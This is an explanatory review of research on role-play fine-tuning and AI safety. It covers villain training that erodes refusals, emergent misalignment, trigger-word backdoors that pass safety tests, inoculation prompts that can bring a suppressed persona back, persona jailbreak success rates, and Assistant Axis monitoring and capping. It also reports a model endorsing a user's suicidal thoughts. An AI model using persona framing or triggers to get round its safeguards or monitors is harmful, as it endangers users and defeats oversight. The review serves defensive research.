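Models fine-tuned to play villains lost the most safety. The model for Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The model for the physicist Stephen Hawking still refused 88.9%. Models for kind characters also lost some safety. The paper's title refers to Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful tone one model used to justify harmful actions.

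A likely reason for the difference is that a villain's ordinary lines already resemble the output of a model without safety training. Gaston's contemptuous lines don't explain how to hurt people, but a model that learns to imitate his contempt may also become less likely to avoid harm. Zhao and colleagues show that safety varies with the character's traits, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

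### How SaRFT chooses and weights examples

Zhao and colleagues presented Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning (SaRFT) at the ACL conference in 2025. It looks for the training examples most likely to damage safety and limits how much the model changes when trained on them.

To find these examples, SaRFT compares three versions of the model. The reference version has no system prompt, the role version has a description of the character, and the unsafe version has the same description plus instructions to behave unsafely. For each user message $x$ and character reply $y$ in the training set, it gives the role version and the unsafe version a score each:

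$$s_v = \log P_v(y\mid x) - \log P_0(y\mid x)$$

Here $P_v$ is the probability that version $v$ gives to the reply, and $P_0$ is the probability that the reference version gives to it. SaRFT flags the example if the unsafe version's score is higher than the role version's. The reference term cancels out of this comparison, so the test is whether the reply is more likely with the unsafe instructions than in the role version. SaRFT flagged 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's.

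A flagged line may be perfectly harmless in itself, and SaRFT still trains on it. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the model gives the character's lines a high probability. $L_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities on the flagged examples have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The model can therefore learn Gaston's boasting freely from most of his lines, while the penalty keeps it closer to its original behaviour on the flagged ones.

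Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three models, each fine-tuned for ten characters. The refusal rates below are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Measure | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | Role-play score | 21.5 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Role-play score | 18.8 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
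| | Harmful requests refused | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Role-play score | 19.9 | 28.6 | 28.7 |
| | Harmful requests refused | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

SaRFT recovered more than half of the lost refusals in every model, with almost no loss in role-play performance. The selection step contributed less to this than the paper's emphasis suggests. When Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty to randomly chosen examples instead, LLaMA-3 refused 82.9% of harmful requests. About 10 of the 14 points that SaRFT gained for this model therefore came from keeping it close to its original behaviour on some of the data, regardless of which examples were used. Selecting the examples added about four points and improved the role-play score.

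The role-play score is a weak measure of acting, because a model playing a villain can match the wording of a reference answer without being frightening. The tests also don't measure whether SaRFT makes models refuse harmless requests, or whether a model fine-tuned with it would notice that a user is bleeding.

### A disposition that a matching prompt can awaken

A model trained to play a villain may refuse harmful requests in ordinary tests and still have learned something from the role that those tests don't reveal. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this with two open models of 8 and 14 billion parameters.

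They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an assistant with one of three traits. The evil assistant wanted to cause harm, the sycophantic one flattered the user, and the hallucinating one confidently made things up. They trained models on these answers and, for comparison, on wrong answers with no particular personality.

Models trained on the evil answers also expressed malice on unrelated topics, while those trained on the wrong answers hardly did. When narrow training leads to broad bad behaviour like this, it is called emergent misalignment. The models trained on evil answers did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so a developer who tested only their abilities would have missed the change in behaviour.

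Su and colleagues then put 100 harmful requests into prompts framed to suit one of the traits. Before the training, the models responded to these prompts with usable harmful content at most 1% of the time. After it, they did so 45% to 81% of the time, depending on the model and trait.

In another experiment, the training set paired the bad trait with a trigger word and included an equal number of good answers without the trigger. The models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. When it was present, matching prompts drew harmful answers 44% to 95% of the time. A safety test without the trigger would have made these models look safe.

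A menacing scene could be a matching prompt for a model trained on villains. Training on fiction may have a milder effect, though, because the evil assistant in this study was trained on answers that gave malicious advice to users with real questions, rather than on a character in a story. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that character fine-tuning could produce fluent role-play while barely changing what a model internally treated as true, whereas emergent misalignment changed this broadly. This is some evidence that a model can learn a part without adopting the character's beliefs. It doesn't show that the model keeps its refusals, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that it often loses some.

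The format of the training data also seems to matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on certain human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. Chapters from a dark novel may therefore be safer training material than the same content rewritten as chat, but a role-play product needs examples of chat.

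### Training a safe role as the default

Pang and colleagues use role-play training in the opposite direction, by giving the model a kind and responsible character as its default. Their method, Supervised Safe-Role Fine-Tuning, has five steps:

1. The researchers collect 609 questions from personality and values questionnaires, along with 240 harmful requests.
2. A language model, Qwen3-Max, writes a detailed description of a fictional person who is honest, kind, polite and good at most tasks.
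3. Qwen3-Max answers all the questions as this person, scores the answers and replaces the weak ones.
4. It rewrites the questionnaire items as everyday situations. For example, "I make friends easily" becomes a question about attending a local event after moving to a new neighbourhood.
5. The researchers train the target model on the questions and answers without the description, so that it learns to respond this way when nobody has assigned it a role.

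Llama 3.1 8B, which had no earlier safety training, at first gave harmful answers to 65.8% of the test requests. Training with the safe role reduced this to 8.7%. Standard safety training on a dataset of the same size, which used the same harmful requests with ordinary refusals, reduced it to 15.3%.

The difference was larger when the researchers forced each reply to begin with "Sure! Here is the answer you requested:". The model with standard training then gave harmful answers 42.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the model with the safe role. This is relevant to fiction, where a character may be halfway through an explanation when the content becomes dangerous.

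The safe role also led to fewer needless refusals. Llama fully answered 54% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 30% after standard training. But it still didn't fully answer the other 46%, which would frustrate a horror writer.

The results were weaker for models that already had safety training, which companies are more likely to build on. Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave harmful answers 7.5% of the time at first, 3.5% with the safe role and 0.9% with standard training. With the forced opening, the safe role raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers from 22.5% to 28.6%.

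### Whether a kind default can play a villain

Pang and colleagues don't report any tests in which the safe role plays a villain. Their prompt for creating the character describes someone who "never offends others", a trait that would make it hard to play a villain like Lord Malachar. The training examples show this person declining harmful requests and being a good neighbour, but none show them enjoying a part in a horror story.

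There is evidence that training a model for good behaviour can make its villains less convincing. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, compared a model before and after a stage of preference training. Its score for fidelity to the character rose slightly in scenes with mostly moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in scenes with mostly immoral ones. The overall score for the immoral scenes still rose, because the stories improved in other ways. The drop in fidelity fits the finding in *Too Good to be Bad* that models struggle with selfish and scheming characters.

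A kind person can play a murderer on stage, so a model with a kind default could still play villains well. But it would probably need examples of a kind person playing such roles, which could go into the same training set. The Malachar test would then show whether the trained model could threaten a knight convincingly and still stop when the player typed "lantern".

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

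Training a model on a villain's lines may make his cruelty part of the model's default behaviour. Developers can try to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which means explicitly requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training examples and leaving the request out after training. Two groups developed the idea independently and published it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model often used capitals but answered in English. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the same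 method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets.

In a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a case closer to writing a villain by training a model on persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit. When the training prompts asked for "a very mean and disrespectful response", the model was less toxic when later given an ordinary prompt. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the method also worked at a much larger scale, reducing emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production training, where the problem came from models learning to cheat on tasks.

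For role-play, this suggests putting a clear instruction to voice a cruel character in a story before each of the villain's lines. Training could then link the cruelty to that instruction instead of to the Assistant persona.

The analogy has an important weakness. Inoculation separates requested behaviour from unrequested behaviour, but a role-playing model also has to distinguish between requests. It should agree to be menacing but refuse to give a working poison recipe, even if the user asks for both. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to comply with requests for the bad behaviour. A developer should therefore ask only for menace in the inoculation prompt, and include examples where the villain's lines are cruel but the recipe is left out.

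The boundary can also fail. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used training data that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question has a particular format. They inoculated the data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this almost eliminated the persona when there was no system prompt. But the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back in some runs, in up to 90% of answers, though not in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring it back. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for prompts very close to that one. The wording therefore matters, but the results don't give a reliable rule for choosing it.

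This is a particular problem for role-play, because users often write instructions like "be funny". Researchers have found similar leaks with other versions of the method. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented marker to separate the bad behaviour from the model's other behaviour, but prompts that negated the instruction often still elicited the bad behaviour.

Several newer methods try to reduce the leaks. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt to only part of the data. This led to less unwanted behaviour than the usual method in all 36 of the paper's comparisons. Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with an add-on to the model that they remove after training. In its basic form, this left fewer and weaker triggers but also preserved less of the wanted behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains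 the model to give its normal answers even when the prompt is present again. A role-play developer could apply this to requests for poison but not to the captain's threats, which are supposed to change with the role.

Developers may also be able to find risky prompts before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the inoculation prompt. Comparing activations predicted this effect better than comparing the text alone.

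### A training set for stories with exits

None of these studies trained a model to play a character in dark fiction, leave the story when a real danger comes up, and then return to the story. A training set for that skill would need examples of each part, including some where the right response is to stay in character.

| What happens in the story | What the model should learn to write |
|---|---|
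| Malachar threatens a captured knight | A frightening speech that stays in the story |
| The apprentice asks the alchemist for the exact dose | A reply in character that moves the plot on without the dose |
| Mara is bleeding, and nothing suggests that the user is | The captain's line about the rum |
| Mara is bleeding, and the user was cooking a moment ago | A short check-in outside the story |
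| The user answers that only Mara is hurt | The captain's next line, without an apology or lecture |
| The user answers that they are hurt | A clear stop, followed by practical help |
| The user tells Malachar to stop | A plain acknowledgement outside the story |

The two scenes in which Mara is bleeding should be nearly identical apart from the evidence about the user. Otherwise the model could learn a shortcut, such as leaving the story whenever blood appears. Developers should write many pairs like this, with different characters and different kinds of danger.

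Training examples that look like emergencies but are harmless should include accounts of real events as well as fiction. In an example from *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), a therapy client describes a past hostage situation in the present tense, as part of a treatment that involves reliving the memory. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the client to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene. A model trained only on emergencies would probably also mistake a novelist's scene for a real one.

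Real emergencies are rare, so a training set with realistic proportions might contain too few to learn from. But if half the stories with a wounded character come from users who are hurt themselves, the model may come to expect a real emergency in every fictional fight. A reasonable compromise is to include many emergencies among a lot of ordinary dark fiction, then measure how often the model checks in needlessly on a realistic mix of stories. Many of the examples in which the model leaves its role should involve villains, since playing them reduced safety the most in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Some exits should also come late in long stories or partway through a reply, because a model that has only practised refusing in its first few words may not manage to stop later.

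Labelers could start from the safety rule in *RoleFUZZER*, under which a villain who treats the safeword as a weakness to exploit commits a clear breach. They should drop that test's ban on acknowledging the game, because a model has to acknowledge the game to check in with the user. They should also give separate marks for acting, noticing danger, leaving the role and resuming it, because a single mark would let good acting make up for a missed emergency.

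Mixing dark training material with ordinary, safe conversations won't necessarily remove the problems it causes. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer who trains a model on pirate villains should therefore test it in stories set at sea as well as with plain questions.

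## Measuring and steering the persona inside the model

A developer can test a model that plays a pirate captain in stories set at sea, but can't test it in every story that users will write. Another approach is to measure the persona while the model runs, using its activations, the numbers it computes internally. If software could detect from these that the model had moved too far from the Assistant persona, it could intervene before the captain gave any bad advice.

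### How a direction can represent a trait

Each layer of a model produces several thousand activations for every token. We can think of them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to ideas that people recognise. Lambert gives the example of Word2vec, an early method for turning words into lists of numbers. If you take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man" and add those for "woman", you get something close to the numbers for "queen".

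Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to personality in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Lambert explains their method, a researcher starts with the name and a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the researcher averages its activations over the words of its answers. Subtracting one average from the other gives the persona vector:

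$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Suppose a model had only three activations per token. If its flattering answers averaged (4, 5, 2) and its blunt ones (1, 1, 2), subtracting the second from the first would give the vector (3, 4, 0). To measure a new answer, we first shrink the vector to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). We then multiply each of its numbers by the answer's matching activation and add up the results to get the answer's projection. Flattering answers have an average projection of 6.4 and blunt ones 1.4, so a new answer at (3, 4, 9), with a projection of 5, is closer to the flattering side. The 9 doesn't affect the projection because flattering and blunt answers have the same average for that activation.

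The same vector can also change what the model does. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Lambert describes a model steered towards "evil". At a strength of 0.5 its advice is slightly less ethical, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. A negative strength suppresses the trait.

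Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the trait. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that trait expression peaked at moderate strengths, while answers became steadily less coherent and relevant as strength increased. *PERSONA* (2026) had smoother results with vectors for the Big Five personality traits, so the outcome probably depends on the trait and the range of strengths.

Monitoring is the more interesting use for safety. The projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the trait will show in the reply, so software could raise a flag before the model starts writing. But someone has to choose which trait to monitor. A monitor for "evil" might well flag Lord Malachar's threats, even though the player asked for them. It would be more useful to know whether the model is still behaving as the Assistant.

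### Finding the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures this in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers listed 275 roles, from editor and jester to oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 responses per role. A second model judged whether each response fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it.

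The researchers discarded the responses that didn't play the role, along with any set of fewer than ten. They then averaged the activations over all the words of the responses that remained, which gave a vector for each role. To represent the default Assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, with instructions to behave normally or with no instructions. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

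$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

The second term is the average of the vectors for fully played roles. A higher projection on the axis means that the model's activations are more like those of the default Assistant and less like those of a model playing a part.

Subtracting any two averages produces some direction, so this alone doesn't show that the axis is important. Lu and colleagues therefore also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the role vectors differ most without using any information about which of them resemble the Assistant. In all three models, the first of these directions had evaluators and consultants towards one end and characters like ghosts and bards towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the edge, only 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. This direction was also similar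 to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

This is good evidence that resemblance to the Assistant is one of the main ways these roles differ inside a model, though the result depends somewhat on which roles the researchers chose. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call the evidence for an organised space of personas promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in smaller open models.

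Steering a model along the axis also changes its behaviour. When the researchers gave Qwen the role of a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style regardless of their role.

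Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining. Lu and colleagues steered base models with the axis they had extracted from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama. The base models then completed prompts such as "My job is to" more often in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. This result fits the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from kinds of speaker the model learned in pretraining.

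In Qwen, "pirate" was one of the five roles least similar to the default Assistant, along with "poet" and "leviathan".

### What moves a model away from the Assistant

The researchers first tested prompts designed to move the model, using 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question from the persona-modulation dataset by Shah and colleagues. The jailbreaks succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model. When asked the same questions without a role, the models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The dataset's roles are characters likely to comply with harmful requests, so the gap would presumably be smaller for a typical character from a novel.

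Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much less common. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because the models mostly still answered but with different content. In one example, Llama played an eco-extremist asked how to disrupt businesses. It suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, and boycotts and reports to regulators with it. The second answer is safe, but a novelist would say that the character is no longer an extremist.

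Models also moved away from the Assistant when nobody was attacking them. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with 100 conversations on each subject. They repeated the experiment with three models as the user. The models being tested stayed within the Assistant's normal range when the subject was coding or writing. All three models tested drifted most in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, with each of the three simulated users.

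The four subjects did not include long role-play, and 15 turns is short. *ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in long sessions where a model works as a coding agent, so even the reassuring result for coding may not hold in longer sessions.

To find out what caused the drift, the researchers analysed 15,000 user messages for each model. The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and less on its previous position. Earlier turns matter indirectly because they influence what the user writes next.

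The kinds of message that moved the models are familiar from role-play. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Kind of message | Effect on the model | How it might appear in the pirate story |
|---|---|---|
| Practical how-to question | Keeps it near the Assistant | "How do you actually clean a cut?" |
| Request to edit or refine text | Keeps it near the Assistant | "Can you shorten the last paragraph?" |
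| Request for a particular voice | Moves it away | "Make the captain rougher and more bitter" |
| Emotional disclosure | Moves it away | "I haven't slept properly since the funeral" |
| Pressure to describe its own experience | Moves it away | "What do you feel when we stop playing?" |

These results may help explain why Luz de Araujo and colleagues found models drifting back towards the Assistant over a hundred rounds, since their simulated users kept to everyday questions. If a user spent a hundred rounds confiding in the captain, the model might well drift away from the Assistant instead.

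They also suggest that check-ins could help. In one conversation, a jailbreak had Qwen play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen gave unethical advice. The user next asked several practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns. If the user with the soaked rag answers a check-in by asking how to stop the bleeding, that practical question may help bring the Assistant back.

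Earlier parts of a conversation also have an influence, because a model stores some of its activations for them and draws on these as it writes. Beckmann and Butlin edited these stored activations in a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being. They moved only the activations for Qwen's own replies, by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, and left the text unchanged. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations, and a language model every time with the edited ones.

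The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through the model's own past replies. If so, a model that has played a captain for an hour should easily resume the role after a check-in, but it could also easily slip back into it during an emergency.

### How distance relates to harmful answers

To test whether moving away from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely, Lu and colleagues had a model answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, recorded its position on the axis, and asked a harmful question in the next turn. They paired each of 2,750 openings with 440 harmful questions.

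The further a model was from the Assistant in the first turn, the more often it gave harmful answers in the second, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate (the correlation squared). Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers.

Among personas far from the Assistant, the role strongly affected how often the model gave harmful answers. The angel and the demon were about equally distant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance alone doesn't make a persona dangerous. Anthropic also notes in its summary of the study that only some distant personas comply with harmful requests at substantial rates.

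Allowing angels and restricting demons would not reliably fix this, because a kind-sounding label can also mislead. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1 towards various personalities and tested whether it would give unsafe answers. A highly conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers 60.0% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a persona that combined the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Perhaps the agreeable persona was more willing to comply with harmful requests. A second model, QwQ-32B, showed no such clear pattern, and Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on villains did more damage than fine-tuning on kind characters. A developer therefore has to test each character's behaviour instead of guessing from its personality.

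The axis also doesn't directly measure whether a model will refuse. Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that, in two small models, the axis was nearly at right angles to the direction that governs refusal.

The way the researchers built the axis creates another problem. Their judge counted a response as full role-play if the model took on the role completely and didn't mention being an AI. That definition covers both an Assistant that plays the captain brilliantly but is ready to stop at the first sign of a real injury, and a model in which the captain has replaced the Assistant. We need to tell these two apart for safety, but the axis may give both the same low score.

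There is some evidence that playing a character and deeply taking one on differ inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that most roles are shallow profiles on top of a deeper persona, and cite a 2026 study by Berczi and Kim in which the Assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests but a deeply induced Voldemort did not. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers further support. Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned to play historical figures, defended the false beliefs of their era only 14.2% of the time when challenged. A measure of how deeply a model has taken on a role might predict danger better than distance from the Assistant does, but nobody seems to have built one for fictional characters yet.

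### How activation capping works

Steering the model towards the Assistant all the time could weaken its other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore designed activation capping, which changes the activations only when the model has moved too far away:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto $v$. The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest projection the developer allows.

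If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 2, then $2 - 5 = -3$. This is less than 0, so the formula becomes $h + 3v$, which raises the projection to exactly 5. If the projection is 7, then $7 - 5 = 2$. The minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change. In both cases, the parts of the activation that don't lie along the axis stay the same.

"Capping" is a slightly confusing name for a rule that sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which adapts the technique to stop models from cheating on tasks, calls such a minimum a "floor" and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

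The researchers tried many thresholds and sets of layers on Qwen and Llama. The best settings applied the rule at neighbouring layers in the middle to late part of each model, eight of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. The threshold in these settings was the 25th percentile of the projections in the researchers' original data, which they say is close to the Assistant's average.

With these settings, capping reduced harmful answers to the persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary). The reduction is relative, so many of the attacks still worked. If a jailbreak succeeds 65% to 88% of the time, a 60% cut leaves a success rate of about 26% to 35%.

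The reduction came with almost no loss on four tests of ability, and some scores rose slightly. The tests covered following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), school mathematics (GSM8k) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench). The researchers included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken a model's "soft skills".

They also replayed several conversations with capping switched on. In the one most relevant to role-play, Qwen was again told to play the insider-trading broker. It still took on the role, but it refused the requests for unethical help or redirected them to legal alternatives. That is close to what a developer of a role-play product would want.

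In another conversation, a distressed user grew attached to Llama and asked whether it could be just the two of them forever. In the replies Lambert quotes, the uncapped model said it wanted to be the user's only connection, while the capped model accepted the role of confidant and companion but said isolating oneself wasn't healthy. When the user later expressed suicidal thoughts, the uncapped model endorsed them, while the capped model recognised them as signs of serious distress.

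This is a great improvement, though the reply about isolation still doesn't ask the user directly about suicide, as a check-in would. Lu and colleagues don't claim the capped replies are the best possible. The replays also reused the user messages from the original conversations, so they can't show how a user would have responded to the safer model.

### Whether a capped model could still play the captain

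None of the four tests of ability measured acting. A model could follow instructions, solve equations and read emotions as well as before, yet play a much duller pirate. *Too Good to be Bad* found that general chat ability poorly predicted how well a model played villains. GLM-4.6, the best villain in that test, ranked tenth in general chat. Unchanged scores on general tests are therefore weak evidence that Malachar would still be frightening.

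The concern is greater if the threshold is close to the Assistant's average, because a character as unlike the Assistant as a pirate will probably fall below it much of the time. Capping would then alter the captain's ordinary speeches about storms and treasure as well as his bad medical advice. The information broker may have survived capping because, unlike Malachar, he has a job that resembles an assistant's. He answers questions about money, and a capped model can still do that with legal answers.

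Studies of other kinds of steering suggest the same. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tuned its steering to change a behaviour without lowering scores on a chosen set of tests. The steering could still damage abilities those tests didn't cover, and its effects did not always carry over to open-ended writing. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that steering affects some prompts much more than others, so a few good scenes wouldn't show that a capped model acts well in general. These studies added vectors at every token, whereas capping intervenes only below a threshold, so it may well do less damage.

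A model's safety can also change while its ability scores stay stable. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined a technique that applies a persona vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait. General knowledge and coherence hardly changed, but steering against hallucination lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it reduced hallucination. Steering against sycophancy had small effects, whose direction depended on the model and the safety test. After a large fall in harmful answers, a developer would want to know whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests.

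The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run because the models and tools are public. A researcher could run the villain scenes from *Too Good to be Bad* on Qwen and Llama, first without capping and then with capping at several thresholds, and repeat the Malachar test to see whether capping makes the models respect "lantern" more often. If a lower threshold preserved most of the safety and the villains' menace, capping would become a realistic option for role-play products. For now, it looks better suited to a general assistant or a companion app with a character meant to be supportive.

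### Other languages and newer models

A replication in November 2026 supports the basic method. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, re-extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B using only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as close as two of their own runs were to each other. The axis therefore doesn't depend on the original list of roles, at least in this model.

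They then extracted an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and was generally lower for languages with less text on the web. Two separate Swahili runs produced axes with a similarity of 0.886, so noise alone doesn't explain Swahili's low similarity to English.

The thresholds carried over even less well. In all 30 languages, the model's ordinary answers fell below the minimum that suits English. A company that applied the English threshold to a story in Swahili would alter the model's activations even when the model wasn't playing a character. Yoo and colleagues used machine translations that no human had checked, which may explain some of the differences. A developer should still calibrate each language separately.

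Their results on jailbreaks are more encouraging. They tested Qwen on a well-known persona jailbreak with harmful requests in nine languages, and the model gave clear and useful help in 51.1% of cases. Steering towards the Assistant reduced this to 22.9%. With strong steering, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis.

A single straight line may also be too simple a measure. *PersonaManifold* (2026) recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three models and found that they lie on a curved surface, so straight-line distances between some of them are inaccurate. The errors were largest where the surface curved most. Lu and colleagues had themselves said that their assumption of a straight line was probably flawed.

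The study's three models were also well behind the best models available when it came out, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside the companies that make Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra can run the same analysis on them, because it requires access to the activations. We therefore don't know whether post-training holds the Assistant in place more firmly in those models, though their better results on safety tests make that plausible.

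### Using the projection as an alarm

If capping might make the model play the captain less well, a developer could leave the activations alone and use the projection as a warning sign. A low or rapidly falling value would prompt a review of the conversation, and the model would keep playing the captain unless the review revealed a problem. Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection to monitor deployed models in real time, but they did not test it as a trigger for check-ins in role-play.

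A false alarm is clearly less harmful than a needless cap. It wastes some computing time and may lead to an unnecessary question, whereas the cap changes the story without the user being told.

The projection measures the state of the model, not the state of the user. It may indicate that the model is more likely to give a harmful answer, but it can't show directly that anyone is bleeding. When an alarm goes off, a second model should therefore first read the draft reply and the recent conversation, before the user sees anything. If the draft contains a working recipe, the system can have it rewritten. The model should step out of the story and ask about the user's situation only if the conversation contains evidence about it, such as the mention of making dinner.

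The threshold would need to be specific to the character. An alarm set to the Assistant's normal range would go off throughout the pirate story, because the captain is never in that range. A better alarm would measure the captain's usual range early in the story and respond to departures from it. Even this could fail, since emotional disclosures and requests for a particular voice both move a model away from the Assistant. When the user asks for a more bitter captain, the projection may fall just as it would if the user had begun to talk about a real bereavement.

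As with any other signal, how much an alarm adds depends on its likelihood ratio. In the earlier invented example, a real place name alone was not enough to justify a check-in. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the probability of danger from 3.9% to about 11%, which is high enough that the model should check in.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared ways of reminding a model of a persona it was simulating. Timing a fixed reminder by measurements of the model's behaviour worked no better than repeating it on a schedule. Reminders about the specific behaviour that had changed were associated with the largest reduction in drift, though drift continued in every condition. The study examined drift from assigned personas, not from the Assistant, but it suggests that an alarm shouldn't just insert "remember to be safe" into the captain's instructions. The second model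 should state what it found, for example that the user may have a real cut that has bled for 20 minutes.

A first test could use the paired stories proposed earlier, in which the user is in trouble in one version and only the character is in the other. A researcher would run both versions through an open model and compare the projections just before each reply. If the projections hardly differ, the alarm can't help find users in danger, though it might still catch harmful content. If they do differ, the researcher would then compare the alarm with a second model that reads every tenth message, which is cheaper to build and works for operators who have no access to the activations.
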